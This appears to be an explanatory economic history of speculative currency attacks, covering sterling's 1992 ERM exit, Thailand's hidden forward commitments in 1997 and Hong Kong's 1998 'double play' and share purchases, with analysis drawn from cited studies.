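The Bank spent about $22 billion that day. It had advised the government to leave the ERM earlier, but while sterling was still a member, the rules required the Bank to buy pounds at the floor from anyone who wanted to sell. The Bundesbank insisted on this, which according to Naef led to heavy British losses.

The Bundesbank also bought pounds, but most of the risk stayed with Britain. Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the governor of the Bank of England, complained to Schlesinger afterwards that the Bundesbank had bought sterling "only for our own account". The Independent reported in October that Britain's published reserves had fallen by only $7.69 billion because the Bundesbank had financed a large part of the defence. Under the ERM's rules, Britain had to repay this financing.

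Raising interest rates did little to discourage sellers. An extra five percentage points of annual interest costs someone who has borrowed pounds about 0.1% a week, which matters little if they expect sterling to fall by 10% within days. Higher rates hurt British households more, because their mortgage rates followed market rates. Eichengreen and Wyplosz calculated that keeping market rates at 20% for three months would raise the cost of a 10% mortgage to 12.4% for the year. The Conservative government had promised to help people own homes, and the country was in recession, so traders could reasonably doubt that the government would keep rates at 15% for long.

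### What the defence cost

The government refused for years to put a figure on the loss, but the Treasury released its estimate in 2005 after a freedom of information request. HM Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005) puts the loss at £3.3 billion, measured at February 1994. Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM* explains that officials compared the actual value of the reserves with what they would have been worth if Britain had not intervened. The loss therefore includes profits that Britain would have made by holding on to its marks and dollars while the pound fell.

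According to The Herald's *John Major's government hid cost Black Wednesday*, the Bank of England sold almost $40 billion of foreign currency in August and September. It received pounds in exchange, and lost money only because those pounds later bought less foreign currency. The Treasury's figure for the loss, £3.3 billion or $4.9 billion, is about an eighth of what the Bank sold. The size of the loss also depends on the dates chosen. Another Treasury paper, *The cost of intervention* (2005), puts it at $4.19 billion for August 1992 to April 1993.

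Less is known about the traders who sold sterling. GlobalCapital's *Old Money* puts the profit of Soros's funds at $1 billion. Soros told *The Times* that October that the funds had sold almost $10 billion of sterling. That would be nearly half of what the Bank spent on 16 September, although the funds had begun selling earlier. These figures rest largely on what Soros told the press. If they are roughly right, the funds made a profit of about 10% on their position, and a good deal of the money Britain lost went to other sellers.

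### The lira, the krona and the franc

Italy had the weakest peg. Its labour costs had risen too fast, and for much of the late 1980s traders priced the lira for delivery a year ahead below the bottom of its band. Its public debt was larger than its annual output, and the government had to renew much of it every year. Each percentage point on the central bank's interest rate added 13 trillion lire to the budget deficit. When the bank raised its rate by 1.75 points to 15% on 4 September, it also gave lenders another reason to worry about the debt. The devaluation on 13 September did not stop the selling, and Italy left the ERM on the same day as Britain.

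Sweden was outside the ERM and had pegged the krona to a basket of European currencies on its own, so it had no right to unlimited support from other central banks. When Finland gave up a similar peg on 8 September, money left Sweden too. *Key Swedish interest rate raised to 75%* (Marshall, 1992) reports that the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, raised its marginal rate from 16% to 24% and then, a day later, to 75%. On 16 September the Riksbank set the rate at 500%.

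The 500% rate applied only to the last part of what commercial banks borrowed overnight from the Riksbank, which charged much less for the rest. In September only 1.6 billion of the 46.6 billion kronor that banks had borrowed carried the top rate, and the average rate was about 50%. Most Swedish mortgage rates also didn't move with market rates. These arrangements helped Sweden keep the 500% rate for a few days, whereas Britain gave up its peg before a 15% rate took effect.

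The government and the opposition agreed on budget cuts, and the Riksbank lowered the rate in steps to 11.5%, but the money that had left did not come back. In one week of November, 158 billion kronor flowed out, compared with 60 billion during the September crisis. The Riksbank could have raised rates again, but it had no assurance that this would work better than the first time, and it let the krona float on 19 November. The Riksbank's *1992* acknowledges that confidence in the krona had largely run out by then. Eichengreen and Wyplosz take the episode to show that very high rates deter an attack only while they last.

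The French franc came under attack as soon as sterling left the mechanism. Between 17 and 25 September the Banque de France spent $35 billion, more than the Bank of England had spent on 16 September. Short-term interest rates rose above 20%, though French banks could still borrow from the central bank at lower rates. The Bundesbank gave support that Eichengreen and Wyplosz call "effectively unlimited". On 20 September French voters narrowly approved the Maastricht Treaty, and within days the selling stopped. Traders who had sold francs had to buy them back, and over the next 23 trading days the Banque de France recovered all $35 billion and made a profit of more than a billion francs.

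Eichengreen and Wyplosz suggest political reasons for this generosity. A European currency made little sense without France, and Denmark, whose krone also survived, was about to vote on the treaty again. French and Danish inflation was also lower than Germany's. But German help, low inflation and the French referendum all favoured the franc in the same fortnight, so its survival does not show which mattered most.

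### Why wider bands helped

The Spanish, Portuguese and Irish currencies all fell over the following months. Heavy selling of the franc resumed in the summer of 1993. In early August the members widened most bands from 2.25% to 15% on either side of the central rate.

This greatly weakened the one-way bet. Suppose a currency's central rate is 100 and traders think it is worth 90. With the old band, the central bank has to buy it at 97.75, so traders who sell at that price make about 8% if the peg breaks and the currency falls to 90. With the new band, the central bank doesn't have to buy until the price falls to 85. The currency can fall to 90 while the peg remains in place, and anyone who sells at that price has no obvious gain to expect and loses money if the currency recovers. For someone selling at the bottom of the band, the maximum loss while the band held rose from 4.6% to about 35%.

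Wider bands also let central banks save their reserves for larger falls. But a peg that allows such large swings does much less to stabilise trade or to persuade people that inflation will stay low. Lamont writes that the ERM "virtually ceased to exist for a while". A few months earlier, Eichengreen and Wyplosz had accepted that bands wide enough to make devaluations unnecessary would remove the incentive to attack. They rejected the idea because they thought that it would damage the system's credibility and that European governments would not tolerate large swings.

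### Were the attacks justified?

According to Hansard, a Treasury minister told Parliament in October 1992 that high German interest rates were the main underlying cause of the crisis and that speculation before the French referendum had triggered it. Economists have disagreed about how much each contributed.

Eichengreen and Wyplosz checked whether rising costs had made the attacked countries uncompetitive and found clear evidence of this only for Italy. They argued that the other attacks were at least partly self-fulfilling, as in Obstfeld's model, and that the Maastricht Treaty had contributed to this. A country forced to devalue might no longer qualify for the European currency and would then have less reason to keep interest rates high. Traders could therefore expect a successful attack to lead to looser policy, even from a government that would otherwise have kept its policy unchanged.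 Eichengreen and Wyplosz pointed to Britain, which soon halved its central bank's interest rate under the same government and Chancellor.

Britain is a weak example of this argument. Naef notes that it joined the ERM to reduce inflation, not out of enthusiasm for Europe, so losing its chance to adopt the European currency can hardly have been the main reason for the change. The rate cuts show that the government had wanted lower rates, but this fits any theory in which the peg had become too painful to keep.

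William Branson, who commented on Eichengreen and Wyplosz's paper, said they had given too little weight to their own account of reunification. He thought heavy German borrowing had raised the proper value of the mark, so pegs that had been reasonable in 1989 no longer were. Eichengreen and Wyplosz answered that by 1992 most countries had already adjusted their prices and costs enough. Branson also asked why a government that knew it would give in should wait for the attack and lose its reserves. British ministers hoped the attack would fail and kept spending reserves for most of a day.

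The traders mostly blamed Germany. In the survey, 68% called high German interest rates a very important reason to expect changes, and only 15% said the same of British inflation. About three quarters agreed that after the first devaluations the markets had "tasted blood". However, only 132 of the 560 traders who received the questionnaire answered it, and they did so five months after the event.

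In the days before the lira's devaluation, the one-year forward rate for sterling was still inside its band, while the franc's had already fallen outside its band. Yet sterling's peg collapsed and the franc's survived. This might suggest that sterling fell without any long-standing weakness, but its band was also much wider than the franc's, so its forward rate could fall further before leaving it.

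Buiter, Corsetti and Pesenti accept that reunification was a real shock but blame governments for responding to it separately. *A Center-Periphery Model of Monetary Coordination and Exchange Rate Crises* (1995), which they developed into a book in 1998, describes countries around Germany that could agree to all devalue moderately. Each is tempted to break the agreement, and if it collapses, a few devalue by much more. Something similar happened on the weekend of 12 September. Schlesinger offered lower German interest rates in exchange for a general realignment of exchange rates, but Italy devalued alone, Germany made only a small cut, and traders turned to sterling. In this account, the shock made some fall in these currencies necessary, but it did not determine how large the fall would be or which countries would suffer most.

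Naef puts more weight on Schlesinger's interview. On an index that combines exchange rates, interest rates and intervention, the pressure on sterling rose from 2.5 on 15 September to almost 50 the next day. Naef used the pressure on other currencies to estimate what would have happened without the interview, and found that sterling would still have been under substantial pressure, but far less. He concludes that nothing else would have driven Britain out at that point. This is hard to establish from such a model, as he partly acknowledges. The index also counts the Bank's purchases and rate rises, so it can stay low while traders prepare to sell, then jump once the Bank starts defending the pound.

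The interview fits Morris and Shin's account of public news quite well. Traders could have guessed most of what Schlesinger said from the lira's devaluation, but now each of them knew that all the others had read the same words. They had learned more from the devaluation itself, which showed that German support had limits. Sterling had probably been vulnerable for months, because German interest rates were high, Britain was in recession and there were no controls on moving money. But an attack large enough to succeed began only when traders saw signs that the Bundesbank would not rescue sterling and that other traders knew this.

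Later work gives fundamentals a larger role in explaining which currencies were attacked. In *The EMS Crisis in Retrospect*, Eichengreen found that statistical models built on the later crises in Mexico and Asia did surprisingly well when applied to Europe in 1992. That would be unlikely if traders had picked their targets at random. Richard Portes goes further and argues in *The Making of the European Monetary Union* (Corsetti, Hale and Weder di Mauro, 2023) that the ERM was doomed once governments began removing capital controls while refusing to change exchange rates.

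### Britain after the ERM

Leaving the ERM helped the British economy. The government could now set interest rates for domestic conditions, and it cut them quickly. A Treasury letter written after the exit called the devaluation "a blessing in disguise". In July 1993, *Recovery credited to ERM exit* (Chote, 1993) reported on an internal Treasury study that attributed the recovery to the exit, contrary to what the government was saying in public.

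The Bank of England also began to target inflation directly instead of an exchange rate. This controlled inflation well enough that some people renamed Black Wednesday, as the day had become known, "White Wednesday". Budd, in *Black Wednesday*, argues that Britain could not have adopted this policy without first having been a member of the ERM. The European Union as a whole did worse and went into a recession that Corsetti and colleagues blame largely on the currency turmoil.

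The political damage in Britain lasted longer. The Conservatives lost much of their reputation for managing the economy and became more hostile to European integration. OMFIF's *Six lessons from Black Wednesday for today’s central bankers* (2022) links these changes to the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union.

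## Thailand in 1997: a weakness hidden in the central bank's accounts

NBER's *Currency and Financial Crises* records that on 26 June 1997 the Bank of Thailand announced that it held $33.3 billion in reserves. Six days later it gave up the baht's peg. In Britain in 1992, traders had mainly doubted that the government would tolerate high interest rates for long. Thailand's government also had difficulty tolerating high rates, but its central bank had also promised most of its dollars to others in contracts that it kept secret even from the IMF.

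### Cheap dollars and failing lenders

Thailand's economy had grown by an average of 7.6% a year for two decades. The government pegged the baht to a basket of currencies dominated by the dollar, which kept the price of a dollar at about 25 baht. In 1993 it created the Bangkok International Banking Facility, through which banks could borrow dollars abroad and lend them to Thai companies. Dollar loans carried lower interest than baht loans, and most borrowers expected the peg to last. Siamwalla (2000), in *Anatomy of the Thai Economic Crisis*, writes that only a small minority of companies hedged their dollar debts by paying to fix the price of the dollars they would need later.

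By the end of 1995 Thailand owed $90.5 billion abroad, $37.6 billion of it due within a year. Its reserves of $38.7 billion were just enough to repay the short-term debt. The central bank had been raising interest rates since 1994 to cool the boom, but as the trilemma would suggest, higher rates only attracted more foreign money.

Much of the money went into property. Finance companies, which raised most of their funds by borrowing in the markets, increased the share of real estate in their lending from 9% in 1988 to 24% in 1996. Many borrowed short-term, partly in dollars, and made longer-term loans in baht. According to the IMF's official history, a rise in interest rates, a fall in property prices or a fall in the baht would each have made some of them insolvent. The government therefore could not defend the peg or abandon it without bankrupting some lenders.

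On 3 March 1997 the Bank of Thailand told ten finance companies to raise more capital and published their names. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money. A fund run by the central bank kept the companies open with loans. It had lent 50 billion baht by the end of February and lent another 80 billion, or about $3.2 billion, in March.

The rescue loans put new baht into people's hands, just as lending to cover a budget deficit would have done. Thailand had seemed safe from the kind of collapse in Krugman's 1979 model because it had run budget surpluses for most of the previous decade. An article published by the IMF (1998) argues that Thai investors took further emergency lending in June as a sign to move their money out of the country, and that the same lending supplied the money they moved.

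### How the central bank hid its losses

Suppose the Bank of Thailand has $37 billion in reserves and traders sell it 250 billion baht for $10 billion. This would reduce its reserves to $27 billion and raise interest rates. To avoid both, the Bank makes a swap with a commercial bank, in which it exchanges the 250 billion baht for $10 billion today and agrees to reverse the exchange in, say, three months.

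| | Published reserves | Dollars promised for later | Reserves minus promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | $37bn | $0 | $37bn |
| After buying 250bn baht | $27bn | $0 | $27bn |
| After the swap | $37bn | $10bn | $27bn |

The published figure is now the same as before the attack, because the promise to deliver dollars does not appear on the Bank's balance sheet. The baht are also back in the market, so interest rates stay low. Siamwalla describes these as the two attractions of the swaps, drawing on the 1998 report of an official commission led by the former central bank governor Nukul Prachuabmoh. But the swaps also let traders borrow the same baht and sell them again.

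The Bank also sold dollars forward directly, so buyers could short the baht without having to find anyone else to take the other side. According to the IMF's 1998 study of the crisis in capital markets, three-month baht interest rates in May were less than three percentage points above dollar rates, so betting against the baht for three months cost at most 0.75% of the position. Traders who expected any devaluation to be 15% needed only a 5% chance of one within three months to break even.

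### The attacks of February and May

Traders had tested the peg in 1996, but pressure grew after the government released poor budget and export figures in January 1997. On 5 February a property developer, Somprasong Land, failed to make a payment on its foreign debt. Foreign banks and fund managers sold baht, and some hedge funds sold baht forward for delivery in August. Two days after the default, Stanley Fischer, the IMF's second-in-command, urged the Thai authorities in a letter to devalue and offered financial support. They refused, and the peg held. By April IMF officials, who did not know about the swaps, thought the crisis had passed.

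The largest attack began on the evening of 7 May, when traders heard that the Hong Kong branch of a major Thai bank was selling large amounts of baht. They guessed that Thai companies were trying to get dollars while they could. That evening the Bank of Thailand called several foreign banks and offered to sell them dollars forward. Traders estimated that it sold $6 billion over the next two days, another $5 billion on 12 and 13 May, and more than $10 billion on 14 May.

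Thai buyers seem to have taken most of the dollars at first. Hedge funds took most of their positions around 14 May, though economists dispute how much they contributed to the crisis. At the end of June, traders estimated that the Bank had promised $26 billion: $7 billion directly to hedge funds, $8 billion to others abroad, $9 billion to foreign banks in Thailand and $2 billion to Thai banks. Some of the banks were acting for clients, including multinational companies that wanted to protect their Thai investments and probably hedge funds.

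The amount that the Bank had left is harder to establish. The San Francisco Fed puts the Bank's reserves at $37.2 billion in December 1996 and $30.9 billion in June 1997, slightly less than the figure announced on 26 June. In August the Bank disclosed that it had promised to deliver $23.4 billion within a year. Subtracting this from the June reserves leaves $7.5 billion.

Other accounts give much lower figures. Business Standard reports that the new finance minister, Thanong Bidaya, found only $1.14 billion available when he visited the central bank in June, enough for two days of imports. The Taipei Times (2001) puts the low point at about $800 million. These figures may refer to different dates or deduct different commitments, but by any of them the Bank could not have withstood another day like 14 May.

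The IMF study argues that subtracting the full amount promised overstates the loss. When a forward contract falls due, the central bank pays dollars but receives baht. A foreign trader who has no baht must first buy them, and if the central bank is the seller, it gets dollars in return. The central bank then loses only the difference between the old and new exchange rates, or $3.75 billion on $25 billion of contracts if the baht falls by 15%. But this calculation assumes that people still want to hold as many baht as before. If Thai savers are selling theirs, traders can buy from them instead, and the central bank does not recover the dollars it paid out.

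### Two prices for the baht

On 15 May the Bank of Thailand stopped selling dollars forward and told Thai banks to stop lending baht to foreigners, except to finance trade. This split the baht market into one inside Thailand and one abroad. Traders abroad who had sold borrowed baht, or had promised to deliver baht soon, could no longer borrow it from Thai banks. They had to buy from the few people abroad who had any, and at times they paid 10% more than the price inside Thailand.

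A trader who had expected to lose at most 0.75% could now lose more than 10%. At that level of risk, the same bet on a 15% devaluation would break even only if the chance of devaluation was above 40%. The trading desks of commercial and investment banks suffered most because many of their contracts were about to expire. Hedge funds that did not have to deliver baht until August could wait. The scramble also brought some dollars back to the central bank.

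The controls preserved the peg for only six more weeks, partly because they discouraged foreigners from bringing money in. Thailand was running a current-account deficit of about 8% of national income, so it depended on foreign money to pay for its imports. An economist in Singapore told The Wall Street Journal that this was why the market did not expect the Bank to maintain the "wall" between the two markets.

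The controls were also aimed at outsiders, but in June the selling came from Thais, who already had baht and did not need to borrow them from a bank. The finance minister resigned on 19 June, caught between a prime minister who had publicly vowed never to devalue and a central bank governor who did not keep the government informed. His successor, Thanong, told the governor to choose between devaluing the baht and floating it. On 27 June the authorities suspended or took over 16 finance companies, which set off a run on most of the others, and on 2 July they let the baht float. By the end of the day it had fallen about 15% in Thailand and 20% abroad, so traders who had kept their positions through the squeeze made a large profit.

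### What an outsider could have worked out

An outsider could have estimated the hidden commitments by subtraction. Traders thought the Bank had sold more than $21 billion in one week of May, yet the reserves it announced on 26 June were only about $4 billion lower than in December. That leaves about $17 billion of sales without a matching fall in reserves, and the Bank had most likely promised to deliver those dollars later. This is nearly three quarters of the $23.4 billion in commitments the Bank disclosed in August.

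Another clue was that Thai interest rates stayed low in early May despite the heavy selling, which suggested that the Bank was returning the baht it bought to the market.

IMF staff reasoned in much the same way. By May they strongly suspected that the Bank had large forward commitments, because it was clearly intervening but its reserves did not seem to be falling. Fischer asked Thai officials for the figures and did not get them. They told him the current total of reserves, but only on condition that he keep it to himself.

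An LLM agent could easily have done the subtraction, but it would have had more trouble finding reliable estimates of the Bank's daily sales. Those estimates came from people who were trading with the Bank or its customers. These traders had an advantage over anyone who knew only the official statistics, and according to the IMF study, the August disclosure confirmed their estimates.

The Nukul Commission went further and said that "any ordinary person in early 1997" could have seen that the peg was impossible to protect. This seems too strong. The public could see the bad property loans, the large short-term debt and the fall in exports, which made the peg look weak. But the central bank's own comparison of Thai prices with those of trading partners did not show an overwhelming case for devaluation, and the bank published nothing that showed how fast its usable reserves were shrinking. *A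 Short Account of the Rise and Fall*, a history of Thailand's technocrats, says that the commission blamed them for taking "unfathomable risks" with the country's reserves.

Thanong later told the Bangkok Post that things would have gone much better if the Bank had disclosed its swaps during the defence. In Morris and Shin's model, disclosure could have helped or hurt. It might have forced an early devaluation while the Bank still had dollars, but every trader would also have known that all the others knew how weak the Bank was.

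Thailand disclosed the size of the Bank's forward commitments in August. The IMF and Thai officials had wanted to keep the figure secret, but the US Treasury insisted on publication, arguing that markets already had a fair idea of it. Investors now saw that the Bank had promised to deliver more than the roughly $17 billion in loans the IMF had just assembled for Thailand, and the baht kept falling. The August reaction is weak evidence of what disclosure would have done in February, when the Bank had promised much less. By early 1998, according to a Thai government letter published by the IMF (1998), the Bank was releasing its forward position regularly, and the IMF was also developing wider standards for such data.

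### How the fall created insolvency

After the float, Thai companies with dollar debts hurried to buy dollars before the price rose further, and their buying pushed the price up. By 12 January 1998 a dollar cost 55.5 baht, more than twice as much as before the float.

A company's net worth is the value of what it owns minus what it owes. For example, a company might own a factory worth 5 billion baht and owe 1 billion baht to a local bank and $100 million to a foreign one.

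| Baht per dollar | Factory | Dollar debt, in baht | Baht debt | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.0bn | 2.5bn | 1.0bn | 1.5bn |
| 30 | 5.0bn | 3.0bn | 1.0bn | 1.0bn |
| 40 | 5.0bn | 4.0bn | 1.0bn | 0 |
| 55 | 5.0bn | 5.5bn | 1.0bn | −1.5bn |

The company has the same factory and owes the same number of dollars. It survives a moderate devaluation but is bankrupt at 55 baht to the dollar. An exporter would do better, because its dollar earnings would also be worth more baht.

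Krugman built his 1999 model around this effect. Suppose the baht would settle at 30 to the dollar if foreign banks kept lending. Companies would remain solvent and repay the banks. If the banks instead expect a collapse, they refuse to renew their loans, companies have to buy dollars immediately, and the baht falls to 55. The companies are then insolvent, so the banks were right not to lend. As in Obstfeld's model, both outcomes are possible in the same economy, but here expectations determine whether the companies are solvent. The government's willingness to defend the peg no longer matters, and the collapse can happen even after the currency has floated.

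The currency may have to fall a long way because a country that can no longer borrow abroad must export more than it imports. Siamwalla reports that Thailand went from a current-account deficit of 8% of national income to a surplus of 12%. Its neighbours were also in crisis and bought less, so most of the change had to come from lower imports.

Roberto Chang and Andrés Velasco argue in *A Model of Financial Crises in Emerging Markets* (2001) that a country is open to a run when lenders could demand more foreign currency at short notice than the country can quickly obtain. Even sound borrowers can then fail, because they have to sell or abandon investments before these pay off. At the end of 1995, Thailand had just enough foreign currency to cover its short-term foreign debt. By June 1997, after subtracting the dollars it had promised, it had at most about a fifth of that amount.

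The defender's choice is also harder in these models. When companies and banks depend on large dollar loans, leaving the peg bankrupts many of them, so a government has good reason to defend it, but companies may keep borrowing dollars in the meantime.

This risk was well hidden in Thai banks. Regulators limited the difference between a bank's foreign-currency assets and its foreign-currency debts. A bank could meet this limit by borrowing dollars and lending the same amount in dollars to a Thai company. But if the company earned only baht, a devaluation would leave it unable to repay, and the bank would still lose money. Siamwalla considers the baht's fall the single most important cause of the banks' bad loans, which eventually exceeded 40% of all lending. When the dollar peaked against the baht, even Siam Cement, one of the country's strongest companies, was technically insolvent.

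The attack caused only part of the insolvency. Many finance companies had made bad property loans years earlier, and the government permanently closed 56 of them. Returns on company assets had also been falling since the early 1990s. The attack exposed these weaknesses, but it also ruined companies that could have survived a smaller devaluation. Thai output shrank by 2.75% in 1997 and 7.6% in 1998, according to World Bank figures cited in Oxford Business Group's *Stable ground*.

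### How the crisis spread

The Philippines gave up its peg on 11 July, and Malaysia stopped defending the ringgit at about the same time. Indonesia floated the rupiah on 14 August. By early October these three currencies and the baht had each lost between 25% and 33% of their value. Korea stopped defending the won on 17 November, and by 23 December a dollar cost almost 2,000 won, about twice as much as in the summer. The rupiah had lost about three quarters of its value by the end of January 1998. Malaysia restricted capital movements in September 1998. Output fell that year by about 13% in Indonesia, 7% in Malaysia and 5% in Korea.

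Trade could explain some of this, because a cheaper baht made it harder for neighbouring countries to compete with Thai exports. In July 1997, just after the baht fell, Fischer attended a conference in Cambridge to discuss a paper in which Eichengreen, Andrew Rose and Wyplosz argued that currency crises spread between countries linked by trade rather than between countries with similar economic conditions. Fischer thought the danger went beyond trade, because many countries in the region had weaknesses like Thailand's.

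The order in which currencies fell supports him. A Bank of Thailand index of the country's trade competitors, which Siamwalla reproduces, gives Hong Kong a weight of 21.1%, Taiwan 19.9%, Singapore 14.2%, Malaysia 8.6%, Indonesia 6.4% and the Philippines 1.9%. Yet by early October Taiwan's currency had fallen by only 2.7% and Singapore's by 6.8%, and Hong Kong's peg was intact. The mismatch between the weights and the falls is large, although the index measures who competed with Thailand, not how much each country's exporters suffered from Thai competition.

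Lenders the countries shared explain the depth of the crisis better than its start. Banks and similar lenders put a net $41 billion into Thailand, Malaysia, the Philippines, Indonesia and Korea in 1996, then withdrew a net $32 billion in 1997. Direct investment by foreign companies fell only from $12 billion to $9.6 billion. But the IMF study found that international banks cut their lending very late, so their withdrawal can hardly have caused the first devaluations. Financial links mattered more for Korea, where investors had borrowed to buy the securities of other emerging markets. When those securities lost value in October, lenders demanded more collateral, which put pressure on the won.

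Reassessment fits the events in Indonesia best. Thailand's collapse led investors to look for short-term dollar debts and weak banks elsewhere, and Indonesia had both. Indonesian banks and companies had trusted the rupiah even after the baht fell. When the central bank widened the rupiah's band on 11 July, local banks first bought rupiah, then began selling within two days. Companies soon sold too, trying to cover their dollar debts as Thai companies had done.

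Korea's accounts also hid a weakness. In November and early December its published reserves fell by $10 billion, but its usable reserves fell by $25 billion, because it held some of its reserves in forms it could not quickly turn into cash. By then traders had also tested Hong Kong's much stronger peg. After Taiwan stopped supporting its currency in mid-October, they began to ask whether Hong Kong would do the same.

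## Hong Kong in 1998 and the evidence on large speculators

Traders sold Hong Kong dollars heavily in October 1997, soon after Taiwan stopped supporting its currency. Hong Kong's currency board followed a fixed rule that drove up interest rates, and the selling eased within days. By August 1998 the authorities believed that a few large funds had found a way to profit from that rule even if the peg held. The government bought about HK$118 billion of shares to stop them.

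### The rule that raises interest rates

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) runs the peg as a currency board, so it has to let interest rates rise when it buys Hong Kong dollars. It deducts them from the accounts that commercial banks keep with it to pay one another, and the banks then compete for the cash that is left.

Together, these accounts normally held only HK$2–3 billion, according to HKMA's *Asian Financial Crisis* (2019), a memoir by Norman Chan, who directed the share purchases and later headed the authority. That was less than US$400 million, so one large fund could have emptied them. On 23 October 1997 the overnight rate reached almost 300% a year. At that rate, a trader who borrowed HK$8 billion would have paid about HK$66 million in interest for one day.

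The overnight rate fell back to 5–6% within days, but one-month rates stayed above 10% for months. They jumped again to 19% in January 1998 and 18.5% in June. HKMA's *Monetary Stability* reports that the higher rates stopped the outflow each time.

High interest rates also push share prices down, because companies pay more to borrow and investors can earn more on deposits. Peter Pang, an HKMA director, told The Independent that "both sides learned" from October.

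### Profiting from the defence

The HKMA called the new strategy a "double play". A fund first borrowed Hong Kong dollars for a fixed period while rates were calm. It also shorted futures on the Hang Seng Index, Hong Kong's main share index. Then it quickly sold the borrowed currency, expecting interest rates to rise under the currency board and share prices to fall.

International development institutions supplied much of the speculative funds' Hong Kong currency. They issued about HK$30 billion of Hong Kong dollar bonds in the first seven months of 1998 and swapped the proceeds for the US dollars they wanted. The funds obtained Hong Kong dollars through these swaps.

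Suppose a fund borrows HK$8 billion for three months and exchanges it for US dollars. It pays 4 percentage points a year more on the loan than it earns on the dollars, which comes to 1%, or HK$80 million, over three months. It also sells 10,000 index futures contracts. On each contract, it gains HK$50 for every point the index falls and loses HK$50 for every point it rises.

| If the peg holds and the index | Currency position | Share position | Total |
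|---|---|---|---|
| falls 1,000 points | −HK$80m | +HK$500m | +HK$420m |
| does not change | −HK$80m | 0 | −HK$80m |
| rises 1,000 points | −HK$80m | −HK$500m | −HK$580m |

To break even, the fund needs the index to fall by 160 points, about 2% of its level that summer. The fund has already fixed its costs, so a jump in overnight rates doesn't raise them. If the peg breaks, the currency position makes money too.

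This changes the calculation in the threshold model, where traders attack any peg weaker than θ* = 1 − t/g, with t the cost of attacking and g the gain if the peg breaks. If the fund expects to earn more on shares than it pays on the currency, t is negative and θ* is above 1. The fund then sells even when it is certain that the peg will survive, so it no longer has to guess whether other traders will join. It only has to sell enough to move interest rates, which was easy when the banks' accounts were so small. *The Double Play* models such attacks formally and examines when speculators with limited credit can profit from them.

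An attacker could learn most of what this required from public documents. The HKMA had explained its rule, and from June 1998 it published forecasts of changes in the banks' accounts almost in real time, to help banks prepare for shortages. Attackers might make similar trades against the automatic support facilities proposed for AI-driven crises if the facilities' triggers are as predictable.

The double play also had a weakness that an ordinary attack on a peg lacks, because nothing kept Hong Kong shares from rising.

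### The government buys shares

The South China Morning Post's *RUN-UP TO THE FORAY* reports that "market riggers" sold US$2 billion of Hong Kong dollars around the start of August and US$4.2 billion in the following week. Overnight interest rates stayed at 6–7% at first. The HKMA was changing foreign reserves into Hong Kong dollars to pay for the government's usual summer deficit, and this replaced the cash that the selling took out. Share prices were falling anyway, amid rumours that both Hong Kong and China would devalue.

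On the morning of Friday 14 August, Chan met the heads of three large brokerages, took them to the HKMA's office and told them to open share accounts for it immediately. The authority had never directly owned shares. Its purchases helped lift the index by 8.5% that day, and it kept buying shares and index futures for ten trading days. On the last day, 28 August, turnover reached a record HK$79 billion and the HKMA was almost the only buyer. The index closed at 7,830, up 18% since the operation began. Chan believed the speculators had been trying to push it down to 4,000.

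The Independent reported an estimate by Joseph Yam, then head of the HKMA, that the funds had borrowed more than HK$30 billion and held about 80,000 short contracts. With that many contracts, the funds would have made more than HK$10 billion if the Hang Seng Index had fallen to 4,000. Its rise to 7,830 cost them almost HK$5 billion, if they held all the contracts throughout.

The HKMA also tried to trap the short sellers by urging long-term investors to stop lending them shares. It asked the clearing house to enforce its rule that sellers deliver within two days, but the clearing house gave them five.

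Two of the funds increased their futures positions during the operation, according to the *Report of the Working Group on Highly Leveraged Institutions* (2000) by the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of financial authorities. Most of the large positions closed only in late September and October. By then Russia had defaulted, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had nearly collapsed, and banks were cutting credit to such funds. The Australian dollar rose almost 7% in 24 hours in early October, although Australia had bought no shares. Hong Kong's share purchases probably prevented a steep fall in August, but the funds' losses elsewhere were a major reason the attack ended.

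The government made a profit on its shares. From November 1999 it sold most of them to the public through an index fund, the Tracker Fund. The profit does not prove that the purchase was prudent, because the government also benefited from a worldwide recovery in share prices. It would have lost around HK$50 billion if the index had fallen to 4,000.

### Investors or manipulators?

Critics abroad accused Hong Kong of betraying the free market, and many said no government had ever succeeded in holding up a share market. Webb-site's *Government Stock Market Intervention* (1999), a local commentary, noted that shares had already lost more than half their value after a bubble burst. It also noted that people use "trading", "speculation" and "manipulation" for the same activity. Hong Kong was in a deep recession, so a fund could have had good reasons to expect lower share prices.

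The authority replied in HKMA's *Why We Intervened* (1998) that it had no objection to bets on falling shares and would even "congratulate" a fund that foresaw the fall. It objected to funds selling the currency to create extreme interest rates so that they could profit on their futures. HKMA's *Currency Manipulation is Exacerbating Hong Kong's Pain* (1998) adds that Hong Kong was prepared to bear the pain of economic adjustment. In another statement, the HKMA blamed the double play for a significant part of the extra interest that Hong Kong dollar borrowers had to pay.

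This defence depends on what the funds intended. The Forum's investigators heard that some had sold heavily when few others were trading, and had placed misleading orders on electronic systems to suggest that the currency had fallen past the HKMA's limit. But some market participants doubted that anyone had pursued a double play. Position data showed that four hedge funds held 49% of outstanding index futures at the end of August, and that one held about a third, so a few funds stood to gain a great deal if shares fell. The investigators had no comparable data on currency positions, so they could not establish whether the same funds had sold Hong Kong dollars to push shares down.

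### A softer rule

On 5 September the HKMA announced seven changes, which its *Strengthening of Currency Board Arrangements in Hong Kong* (1998) describes as making the system "less susceptible to manipulation". It guaranteed to convert the money in banks' accounts into US dollars at a rate of 7.75 Hong Kong dollars to one US dollar. It also let banks borrow cash overnight, as often as they liked, against its debt securities. US dollars already fully backed those securities, so the loans did not create unbacked money. Banks that borrowed a lot paid a higher rate, which preserved some of the old pressure on sellers of the Hong Kong dollar.

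The first test came within two weeks, when money left Hong Kong and on 16 September the forecast balance of the banks' accounts was minus HK$7.5 billion. The overnight rate peaked at 9.25%, according to *FINANCIAL AND MONETARY AFFAIRS*, a chapter of an official yearbook. It had approached 300% the year before. The outflow stopped without such a high rate. A fund selling Hong Kong dollars to push shares down would now have had a much smaller effect on interest rates.

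The change risked weakening the peg's credibility. In *Discount window an alternative to panic*, Van Der Kamp notes that some critics had already seen the HKMA's earlier lending facility as tinkering with the rules of a currency board. Rafael Hui, the secretary for financial services, conceded in the South China Morning Post's *HKMA reform poses worry* that foreign investors might conclude Hong Kong was unwilling to bear high interest rates. In the models of Obstfeld and others, traders look for this reluctance. Hong Kong accepted the risk to get a rule that was harder to exploit. Its interest rates fell over the following months, though rates were also falling elsewhere.

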